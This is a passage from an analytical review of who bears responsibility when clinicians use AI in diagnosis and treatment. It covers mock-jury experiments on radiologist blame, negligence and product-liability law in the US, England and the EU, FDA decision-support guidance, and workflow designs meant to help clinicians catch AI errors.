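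Surveys give a rough idea of what people think before they judge a particular case. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 research protocol that summarises earlier surveys, the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions liable. Citeline's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?* describes a survey of over 1,000 endoscopy patients, most of whom considered both hospitals and endoscopists responsible for mistakes by AI devices. Patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted an identifiable physician to answer for every decision. But patients who want doctors to be answerable in general might still excuse a doctor for a particular mistake.

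### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, had 1,334 American adults judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682) on a scan. Participants answered one yes-or-no question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding against the radiologist.

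Everyone in each group read about the same miss. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Against the radiologist: brain bleed | Against the radiologist: cancer |
|---|---|---|
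| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of participants who found the radiologist at fault was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when the radiologist used no AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the share was about the same as with no AI.

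Bernstein calls the effect of a correct flag an "AI penalty". In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, he suggests that people often think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That may partly explain the penalty, but the penalty isn't necessarily a bias. A radiologist whom the software has warned about a bleed has more information than one working alone, so it is reasonable to expect more of them. It is harder to say whether the extra information justifies a penalty of 17 points.

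Disclosing the AI's error rates greatly reduced blame of the radiologist in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, blame fell by only six or seven points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group.

These numbers may not have been a good reason for anyone to change their mind. The 1% is the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, software that cleared every scan without analysing it would also have a false omission rate of 1%. A juror who didn't realise this might think the software was very accurate and conclude that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

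The 50% is the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, an alarm that is right half the time means a bleed is ten times more likely than usual, so a careful radiologist would take it seriously. Participants seem to have taken the figure as a reason to excuse the radiologist, perhaps because it sounds like a coin toss. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could answer with a different statistic, such as the share of all bleeds the software detects.

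### Reading the scan twice

The same research group then tested whether it matters how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026), 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that can worsen a bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage.

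Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI result already available. Of these, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided against the radiologist, close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment. The others read that the radiologist had used two-pass reading, first without the AI and then with it, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided against the radiologist. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that this share is close to the result when the radiologist used no AI.

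Penn State's press release *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes mock jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading. The share who did so was 75% rather than 53%, a gap of 22 percentage points and a relative increase of 41%, so "almost 50%" is a generous rounding. The result would sound larger still if reported as the share who sided *with* the radiologist, which rose from 25% to 47%, an increase of 86%.

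AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to a machine. The deference explanation fits the vignette badly, because the radiologist who read once had rejected the AI's result. Participants may have given credit for looking twice, or for forming an opinion before the AI result appeared. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered. Adding a radiologist who reads the scan twice with the AI result visible both times would help separate the two.

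The radiologist in the two-pass version also missed the bleed twice, and so had more opportunity to prevent the harm than the radiologist in the other version. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to see. But the vignette doesn't show how carefully the radiologist looked the first time, and in a busy department the first reading might take only a few seconds.

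### Following or rejecting advice on treatment

An earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), covered treatment instead of diagnosis. About 2,000 American adults, recruited in March 2020, each read about a physician treating ovarian cancer with help from an AI system that the hospital used routinely. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the physician either followed or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

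Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide cases. A higher number means a more lenient judgement.

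| AI's advice | Physician's response | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

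In the 2020 sample, physicians scored 1.22 points higher when they gave the dose the AI recommended than when they gave the same dose against its advice, whether that dose was the standard one or five times the standard. Giving the standard dose instead of the higher one raised the score by only 0.68 points. A physician who gave the higher dose because the AI recommended it therefore scored higher than one who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice.

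By 2023, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points in American participants' ratings, again for either dose. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as a replication, but the effect, though in the same direction, is about a third the size of the original. People may have become less impressed by medical AI, although differences in the samples or question wording could also explain some of the change.

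The German physicians were the most lenient judges overall. They rated a colleague 0.76 points higher for giving a nonstandard dose if the AI had recommended it. For the standard dose, the difference was 0.24, which could be due to chance. This suggests that when experts judge a clinician, AI advice may help the clinician most if the treatment was unusual. But the physicians worked at four university hospitals, and few of them may have had the forensic experience of a court expert.

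### Blaming the hospital

In the experiments discussed so far, participants judged only the doctor. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, examined how people respond to the hospital after a missed diagnosis. In its first experiment, about 300 people, nearly all British, held the hospital most responsible when AI had worked alone (average rating 5.80), less so when AI and a physician had worked together (5.10), and least when a physician had worked without AI (4.67).

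A second experiment, with about 600 people, compared three kinds of collaboration. The table gives average ratings, apparently on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who did the work | Hospital's responsibility | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI and physician, "autonomous" | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI and physician, "sequential" | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
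| AI and physician, "interactive" | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Adding a physician did not by itself protect the hospital from blame. When the physician and AI worked interactively, people held the hospital about as responsible as when the physician worked alone. When they worked one after the other, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for AI alone. This is a concern for hospitals that rely on a clinician to sign off on finished AI output, because that review is usually sequential. The evidence on legal action is less clear, since the results for interactive work did not differ significantly from those for either AI alone or a physician alone.

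This experiment may show a moral crumple zone, in which the physician absorbs the hospital's blame. Close involvement may make the hospital look less responsible because people blame the physician instead, or because they think the hospital took proper care, without shifting blame to anyone. The three ratings concern only the hospital, so they fit both explanations.

How much people blame a hospital also depends on what happened to the patient. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), about 400 participants read about a hospital whose AI assessed emergency patients. They blamed the AI, its developer and the hospital more if the patient died, with the largest increase for the hospital. All the mock-jury experiments involve serious harm, so they can't show how people would judge the same mistake if the patient had recovered.

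### An incentive to follow the flag

A radiologist who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit has a reason to hesitate before overruling an AI flag. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, said in Penn State's press release, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects patients to have more follow-up tests and more anxiety as a result.

Suppose AI flags 100 brain scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of them do show a bleed. If the radiologist overrules every flag, he or she is right 95 times, but five patients have a record showing that the software was right and the radiologist was wrong. If the radiologist reports a bleed every time, those five have no complaint, but the other 95 get a false diagnosis, and any of them who were having a stroke may not get a drug they needed. A 5% chance of bleeding in the brain is worth a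 second look, but fear of a lawsuit could make radiologists defer to the AI even when a second look should have settled the question.

The incentive to follow the AI is weaker for all-clears. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, participants found fault nearly as often as when there was no AI, so a radiologist can't count on a "normal" result as a defence. But in the brain bleed case, only 34% sided against the radiologist after hearing that 1% of the AI's all-clears were wrong, compared with 56% when no AI was involved. If radiologists expect jurors to hear error rates, they could feel less pressure to follow flags, but they could also have less legal reason to search cleared scans closely.

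For treatment advice, the incentive to follow the AI depends on whether its advice is standard. All three groups in Tacconelli's study judged physicians more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for following it. When the advice was nonstandard, judgements of physicians who followed it and those who rejected it were statistically equivalent, so physicians could decide for themselves with little effect on how others saw their decision.

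Deferring to the AI is not always the safest policy. Tobia and colleagues point out that liability also depends on whether the patient is harmed. A physician who is very sure that the AI is wrong can usually protect both the patient and themselves by overruling it, because a patient who recovers has little reason to sue. These experiments measure how jurors might react, not what doctors do. Tacconelli and colleagues think that doctors don't mechanically follow their expected liability, and that liability is more likely to influence them through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

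### Which results test for a moral crumple zone?

Across Tobia's experiment and the two on radiologists, participants read ten versions involving AI, counting the bleed and cancer cases together. In six, the AI was right and the doctor overruled it. Blaming the doctor in those cases means punishing an independent judgement that turned out badly. That is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, in which a machine fails and a person takes the blame for not stopping it.

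*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) warns that observers may blame a clinician who fails to step in, because that failure is the cause they see most easily. The relevant evidence comes from the four versions in which the AI was wrong and the doctor's decision matched its output.

Tobia's results are the most reassuring. Of the four physicians, the two who followed wrong advice received the highest ratings, 5.77 and 5.09 out of 7. Participants evidently didn't think that a physician should always have recognized the AI's mistake. But the experiment didn't include a physician working without AI, so it can't show whether the wrong advice protected the physicians from blame or participants would have been just as lenient without it.

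Bernstein's experiment includes that comparison, and the AI's failure gave the radiologist little protection. Averaged over the bleed and the cancer, the share of participants who found the radiologist at fault was four percentage points lower when the AI also missed the abnormality. Assuming equal-sized groups, the margin of error runs from a fall of about twelve points to a rise of about four.

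How fair this is depends on how the AI affected the radiologist. If the radiologist would have missed the bleed anyway, the AI made no difference and the blame should stay the same. But in Taib's study, the software's misses misled experienced readers. If the radiologist in the vignette was misled in the same way, they had a worse chance of finding the bleed than an unaided colleague but received about the same blame. That would be a mild form of moral crumple zone. We can't tell from the vignette which happened, because the AI and the radiologist could both miss the bleed without one influencing the other.

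The yes-or-no question also doesn't let people blame anyone else. When people can rate the human and the AI separately, they divide responsibility between them. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked people about a driver using an AI assistant. On a 200-point scale, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the assistant was active than when it was off. They still held the driver far more responsible than the AI. A follow-up with an ordinary warning device found no significant drop in the driver's rating.

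A court can't order an AI to pay damages, though, so someone else has to bear its share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who people think that should be in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They had 199 Americans divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as lost data and a harmful weight-loss plan, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

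When the AI was removed from the list of parties to blame, participants did not always shift its share to the company. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. This is the most direct evidence that removing the AI as an option can shift blame onto the person who used it. None of the scenarios involved a clinician, though. A jury might expect more of a trained radiologist than of someone asking a chatbot for a diet plan, or might have more sympathy for a radiologist whose employer chose the software.

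A proper test would vary how much control the clinician had. Participants could read about a radiologist who signs off a scan that AI has wrongly cleared. In one version, given to some participants, the radiologist has ample time and knows the software's weaknesses. In the other, the hospital allows one minute per scan and nobody has passed on the manufacturer's warning about this kind of tumour. Participants would then divide 100 points of blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the software company. If the radiologist's share were hardly lower in the second version, people would be ignoring most of what the four questions about information, time, authority and a realistic chance are meant to capture. The researchers could also tell some participants how many other radiologists had missed the same tumour, to see whether this affects how they assign blame.

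Vignettes in which a clinician follows a false alarm would be just as useful. In the t-PA example, a radiologist could accept a wrong AI flag, and a stroke patient could lose the chance of treatment. Jurors might also blame a doctor for deferring to the AI, even if the doctor did so to avoid blame.

### What a vignette leaves out

Mock jurors read a few paragraphs, while real jurors may spend days looking at scans and listening to experts. Seeing the scan could make jurors harsher on the radiologist because of hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and laypeople can see it too, it is hard to convince them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. Seeing the scan might also shrink the AI penalty, because jurors who can already see the tumour learn less from hearing that the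 software found it.

Experts for the two sides would also argue about the AI. One might tell the jury that no competent radiologist ignores such a flag, and another might say that radiologists dismiss dozens of them every week. Tobia and colleagues suggest testing whether laypeople tend to side with the expert who favours the AI.

Short vignettes also tend to leave out evidence from medical records. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* describes an experiment in which Barry and colleagues had groups of laypeople consider a real lawsuit over a prostate cancer blood test. The case did not involve AI. In the groups whose version had no note of the doctor discussing the test's risks and benefits, 83% found negligence. One participant's reason was "Not documented, not done." Jurors might similarly go easier on a radiologist who wrote down why they rejected an AI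 flag, and a future experiment could test this.

Deliberation could magnify the differences between conditions. If 73% of people would side against a radiologist who overruled a correct AI, about 92% of randomly chosen twelve-person juries would begin with a majority against the radiologist. When no AI was involved, 56% found fault, and at that rate about 56% of juries would begin with such a majority. So if the initial majority usually prevailed, a 17-point gap in individual judgments would become a gap of more than 35 points in jury verdicts. But jurors can also correct one another, for example about what a false discovery rate means.

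Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' likely reactions still matter, because both sides consider how a trial might go when they negotiate a settlement. A hospital's lawyers might therefore offer a patient more if the AI had flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed.

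## Where do the law and professional rules place responsibility?

The mock jurors had a few minutes to decide whether a radiologist had met a duty of care. In a real lawsuit, that duty is one part of negligence law, which covers most claims by patients who believe poor care harmed them. The patient must first show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, which is seldom in doubt once treatment has begun. The court then decides what standard of care applied and whether the clinician breached the duty by falling below it. The patient must also prove that the breach probably caused the injury (causation).

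A radiologist who missed the tumour behind the heart on an AI-cleared X-ray isn't automatically in breach of duty. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes American malpractice law as comparing the doctor with a reasonably prudent physician in the same specialty and circumstances. If most careful radiologists would also have missed the tumour, the patient should lose. The patient may also lose on causation. In England, if a prompt diagnosis would have given them only a 40% chance of a cure, they usually can't show that the delay deprived them of one, however careless the reading was.

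In principle, this standard protects clinicians from much of the misplaced blame that Elish describes, because it holds them only to what a competent person would have caught, but courts have to rely on expert witnesses, who may judge with hindsight.

### Why the claim reaches the clinician first

A patient's lawyer can use a signed report to show who made a decision and when. The law also tends to treat AI as an adviser, which leaves the decision with the person who took the advice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) calls it a "legal fiction" that AI systems only ever advise. Under this fiction, liability always falls on the professional who negligently failed to notice the bad advice. This reasoning could turn clinicians into "liability sinks", who absorb liability for the AI's errors.

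The same reasoning can also leave the patient without compensation. *A New Argument* points out that clinicians are unlikely to catch most of an AI system's errors, especially if their employer has told them that it performs better than they do. It is hard to call a clinician negligent for missing an error that even senior clinicians miss. So an AI error could leave a clinician unfairly blamed or a patient uncompensated, depending on what the court thinks a reasonable clinician would notice. A no-fault scheme would avoid this by paying injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.

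A patient can usually sue the hospital, because employers have to pay for their employees' negligence, but the claim requires a finding that the clinician was at fault. Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that this rule about employers fits software badly, since an AI system isn't an employee and a distant company controls its design. The patient could instead argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by allowing only one minute per scan. To prove that, the patient would need to know how the department planned its work.

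Suing the developer is harder still. Berz explains that an AI error doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because even well-tested systems produce some false alarms and false all-clears. The developer, a company that adapted the system, the hospital and the clinician may also share control over it, and the patient may not be able to find out which of them introduced the fault.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

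American developers may have a further defence in the learned intermediary doctrine, which comes from lawsuits over prescription drugs. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn about its product's risks by warning the prescribing doctor instead of each patient. The doctor knows the patient and can judge which risks matter, so the doctor has to pass the warning on. If the doctor fails to, the patient has a claim against the doctor for malpractice or lack of informed consent. *AI in Radiology* (2024) describes the same protection for medical device makers.

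Etkin and Joralemon distinguish between AI that advises clinicians and AI that advises patients directly. If software in a patient's record flags a drug interaction to the doctor, the doctor is still the intermediary, and the learned intermediary doctrine may protect the developer. If a chatbot gives the patient the same advice, the developer loses that protection because there is no intermediary. A developer therefore has a legal reason to want a clinician's approval on every output, even if the clinician catches few errors.

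The doctrine covers only claims that a company failed to warn, so a patient can still argue that the software was badly designed. It also protects the company only if the company gave the doctor an adequate warning. If a developer knew that its software often missed tumours behind the heart and told nobody, the doctrine shouldn't protect it.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the doctrine fits generative AI poorly. Courts assume that a doctor is well placed to evaluate a product's risks for a particular patient. But if a language model invents a convincing chain of evidence, a doctor in a busy clinic is less able to detect this than the developer. That seems right for invented research, but less convincing for facts about the patient. Etkin and Joralemon describe a test in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil.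 Taken together, the two drugs can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Only someone with the patient's chart would know that the patient was taking verapamil.

Doctors' duties may also grow. Etkin and Joralemon think a careful doctor may soon have to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. As clinical AI improves, failing to consult it could become malpractice too. They advise doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI suggestion.

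### England: what would responsible doctors do?

English courts judge doctors largely by what other doctors consider proper. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. The defendants were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted treatment without them. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the court held that such an opinion must also have a logical basis. Courts give weight to guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the health service. Following them is strong evidence of reasonable care, and a doctor who departs from them should be able to explain why.

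Applying these rules to AI, Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow its recommendations, even if it outperforms the average doctor. She thinks such a duty could arise if regulators had approved the tool, a body such as NICE had endorsed it for that use, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it had produced its result. A doctor who then rejected the result would need a reason beyond unease about AI, such as evidence that the tool works poorly for patients like this one.

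A doctor who follows wrong advice may also be held responsible. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests because an AI tool failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. Relying on it might be unreasonable if the doctor had used the tool outside its intended purpose, overlooked symptoms that contradicted its result, or accepted an unexplained result when the patient's life was at stake.

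Berz's requirement for an explanation may help least when software finds nothing, because the software then often displays nothing to explain. She also leaves out generative AI, so her analysis doesn't settle what a doctor owes a patient when approving an AI-drafted note.

A missing record can count against a party that had a duty to make or keep it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a missing call log didn't count against the defendant, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that courts could extend this reasoning to AI, so that a hospital that should have kept the software's output but didn't would not benefit when the patient can't prove what the software displayed.

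Berz says her proposal would move part of the burden from clinicians to the organisations that design, approve and endorse AI systems. These organisations would have to supply the evidence that makes reliance reasonable, so a doctor could point to NICE's recommendation instead of having to defend an algorithm. The shift would be modest, because the doctor would remain the legally accountable decision-maker and the patient wouldn't gain a new claim against the developer. Where nobody can work out whose error caused the harm, Berz suggests considering no-fault compensation or dividing liability in proportion to each party's role.

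### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems but doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient. It classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. Berz says most diagnostic AI needs this assessment.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

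- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it safely.

The AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to make awareness of automation bias possible, but not to prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for concentrating on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias, and argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The earlier experiments partly support this criticism, since warnings didn't prevent the Volvo drivers' crashes and helped Skitka's students only with commission errors. A company might try to comply by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, but that wouldn't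 change a radiologist's worklist.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, such as hospitals. They have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Berz adds that deployers have to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties affect clinicians' working conditions more directly, though Article 26 sets no minimum time for checking an output.

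Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a cancer has been missed. If a patient learns of the tumour a year after the X-ray, the hospital may already have deleted the log of what the software displayed. Unless another rule required the hospital to keep the log, the patient would have a weaker argument that the court should count its absence against the hospital.

These high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act's rules were due to apply in stages, ending on 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The duties for AI in medical devices now begin on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They begin earlier, on 2 December 2027, for what the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*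 calls stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education.

The rules could change again before 2028. The amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already offers equivalent protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also revise medical device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that this revision would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

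The amendment also weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy", but now have to take measures to support its development.

### A more direct claim against developers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier for patients to claim compensation from the developer. It covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces left in doubt.

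The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causation once the patient has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

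One missed tumour probably wouldn't prove that the software was defective, because every diagnostic tool makes some mistakes. The patient would have a stronger case if the software missed tumours behind the heart far more often than the company had claimed. The patient could win without proving that the radiologist was negligent. If the claim succeeds, a clinician's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from others.

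The directive doesn't change the law in England, since the United Kingdom has left the EU. Within the EU, each country's own law still governs negligence claims against clinicians. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but later withdrew it.

### When can American software avoid FDA review?

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets a 2016 law that excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, sets out four criteria. To qualify, software must:

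1. not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings;
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

AI that reads mammograms therefore remains a device, even if it clearly displays its reasons. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a report by summarising a radiologist's own findings and proposing a diagnosis for the radiologist to review. The rules do apply if the software also analyses the scan to produce the findings.

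To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's data, methods and test results in plain language. The output should also alert the clinician to problems with the patient's data, such as missing values. Software for urgent decisions can't avoid the device rules, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a proper review. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours won't be. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason and says it increases when people have to act quickly.

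Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA already took this approach to urgent decisions in 2022, under a different criterion. The agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, which matters because a long worklist can make almost any decision urgent. A doctor with 30 seconds for a routine prescription has no more time to review the software's reasoning than one in an emergency.

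The guidance also relies heavily on giving clinicians information. A developer has to make review possible, and may sometimes need to test whether users understand the product, but doesn't have to show that clinicians catch its errors. In Qazi's experiment, wrong recommendations seem to have misled many trained doctors who had about 12 minutes for each case. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't decide malpractice claims. But if a product avoids FDA review because doctors can check its recommendations, the developer could argue that the doctor should have checked them.

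### Professional rules

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them whether or not a patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, adopted guidance on AI in 2024 that places responsibility on the doctor. A doctor who uses AI should be able to explain why they followed or departed from its recommendation. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The guidance is advisory, so each board decides whether to adopt it.

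The mock-jury experiments suggest that radiologists have an incentive to follow every AI flag. Requiring them to justify agreeing with the software, as well as overruling it, could partly counter that incentive.

Professional associations also want clinicians to stay in charge. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both say that AI must remain in a "supportive role", according to Advisory Board (2026). Advisory Board contrasts this position with a *JAMA* opinion piece in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks on its own by 2030. One co-author is a venture capitalist and another heads a health company, so both may have a commercial interest in that outcome. If the prediction is right, there will be no clinician to sue over some decisions, and American developers will find it harder to rely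 on the learned intermediary doctrine.

### Very few judgments so far

There is very little case law on clinicians who review AI outputs, so Berz works out the English position from cases on subjects such as electroconvulsive therapy and workplace noise, none of which involved AI. The AI lawsuits that Etkin and Joralemon discuss are about consumer chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot could be a product in a design-defect claim. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the decision. A wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in August 2025, relies on similar theories.

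These cases suggest that some American courts will allow product liability claims against AI developers. They don't show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a doctor, because no doctor had reviewed what the chatbots told their users.

There are too few court judgments to show whether clinicians are taking the blame for AI failures they couldn't reasonably have caught. The shortage doesn't mean that AI errors rarely harm patients, because settled claims leave no judgment and a patient may never learn that the hospital used AI.

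### Do doctors have to judge AI perfectly?

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that this uncertainty already harms doctors. According to their 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), doctors have to use AI to reduce errors while remaining responsible for knowing when to override it. They can go wrong by accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one, and often cannot see how the system reached it. The authors call this burden "almost superhuman", and Myers compares it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it in McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025). The authors warn that the burden could lead to more burnout and more errors.

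Both risks are real. In the Guangzhou lung pathology trial, rejecting correct AI readings led to far more mistakes than accepting wrong ones.

Berz emphasises that negligence law holds doctors liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, not for making one that turns out to be wrong. She also defends holding all doctors to a common standard, because it lets people rely on a basic level of care without investigating the doctor who treats them. This is a strong argument for a clear duty, since a patient can't know which software their radiologist used or how well the radiologist understood it. If confusion about AI were an excuse, the patient would bear the harm from a risk they couldn't control.

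The duty may not make doctors check more carefully. In Liu and Wu's small experiment, telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. The better reason for the duty is that it gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible for the decision.

Patil and her co-authors want healthcare organisations to take on more of the burden, for example by tracking when AI advice turns out to be wrong and telling doctors what they learn, but they don't propose to release doctors from this duty. A doctor can have a duty to check with reasonable care while the hospital has a duty to provide the time and information to do so. Negligence law already leaves room for a claim against the hospital on that basis, but the patient's lawyer will see the radiologist's name on the report well before learning how much time the hospital allowed for it.

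## Which changes to the work help clinicians catch AI errors?

A hospital usually can't change how its AI software works, but it decides when clinicians see the output, how many cases they read and whether anyone tells them what they missed. Changing any of these might help clinicians catch more AI errors, but each change takes time or causes other mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

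### Reading the case before seeing the AI output

If radiologists have to commit to an answer before they see the AI output, the output can't guide their first search. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* gives this as an example of cognitive forcing, techniques that keep people actively thinking about a case.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven vets saw the AI output from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the output and could change their answers. The table covers the findings on which experts were most likely to agree.

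| | AI output from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first seems to have protected the vets slightly from wrong AI output, but they also gained slightly less from correct output. On these figures, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, but this AI was 94% accurate across all findings. Overall accuracy weights false alarms and misses equally, though, and vets who answered first missed slightly fewer findings, both when the AI was right (8% against 11%) and when it was wrong (25% against 27%). With so few vets, any of these differences could be due to chance.

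The vets who answered before seeing the AI's output made little use of it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those the AI contradicted. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may make people reluctant to change it, even when the AI has found something they missed.

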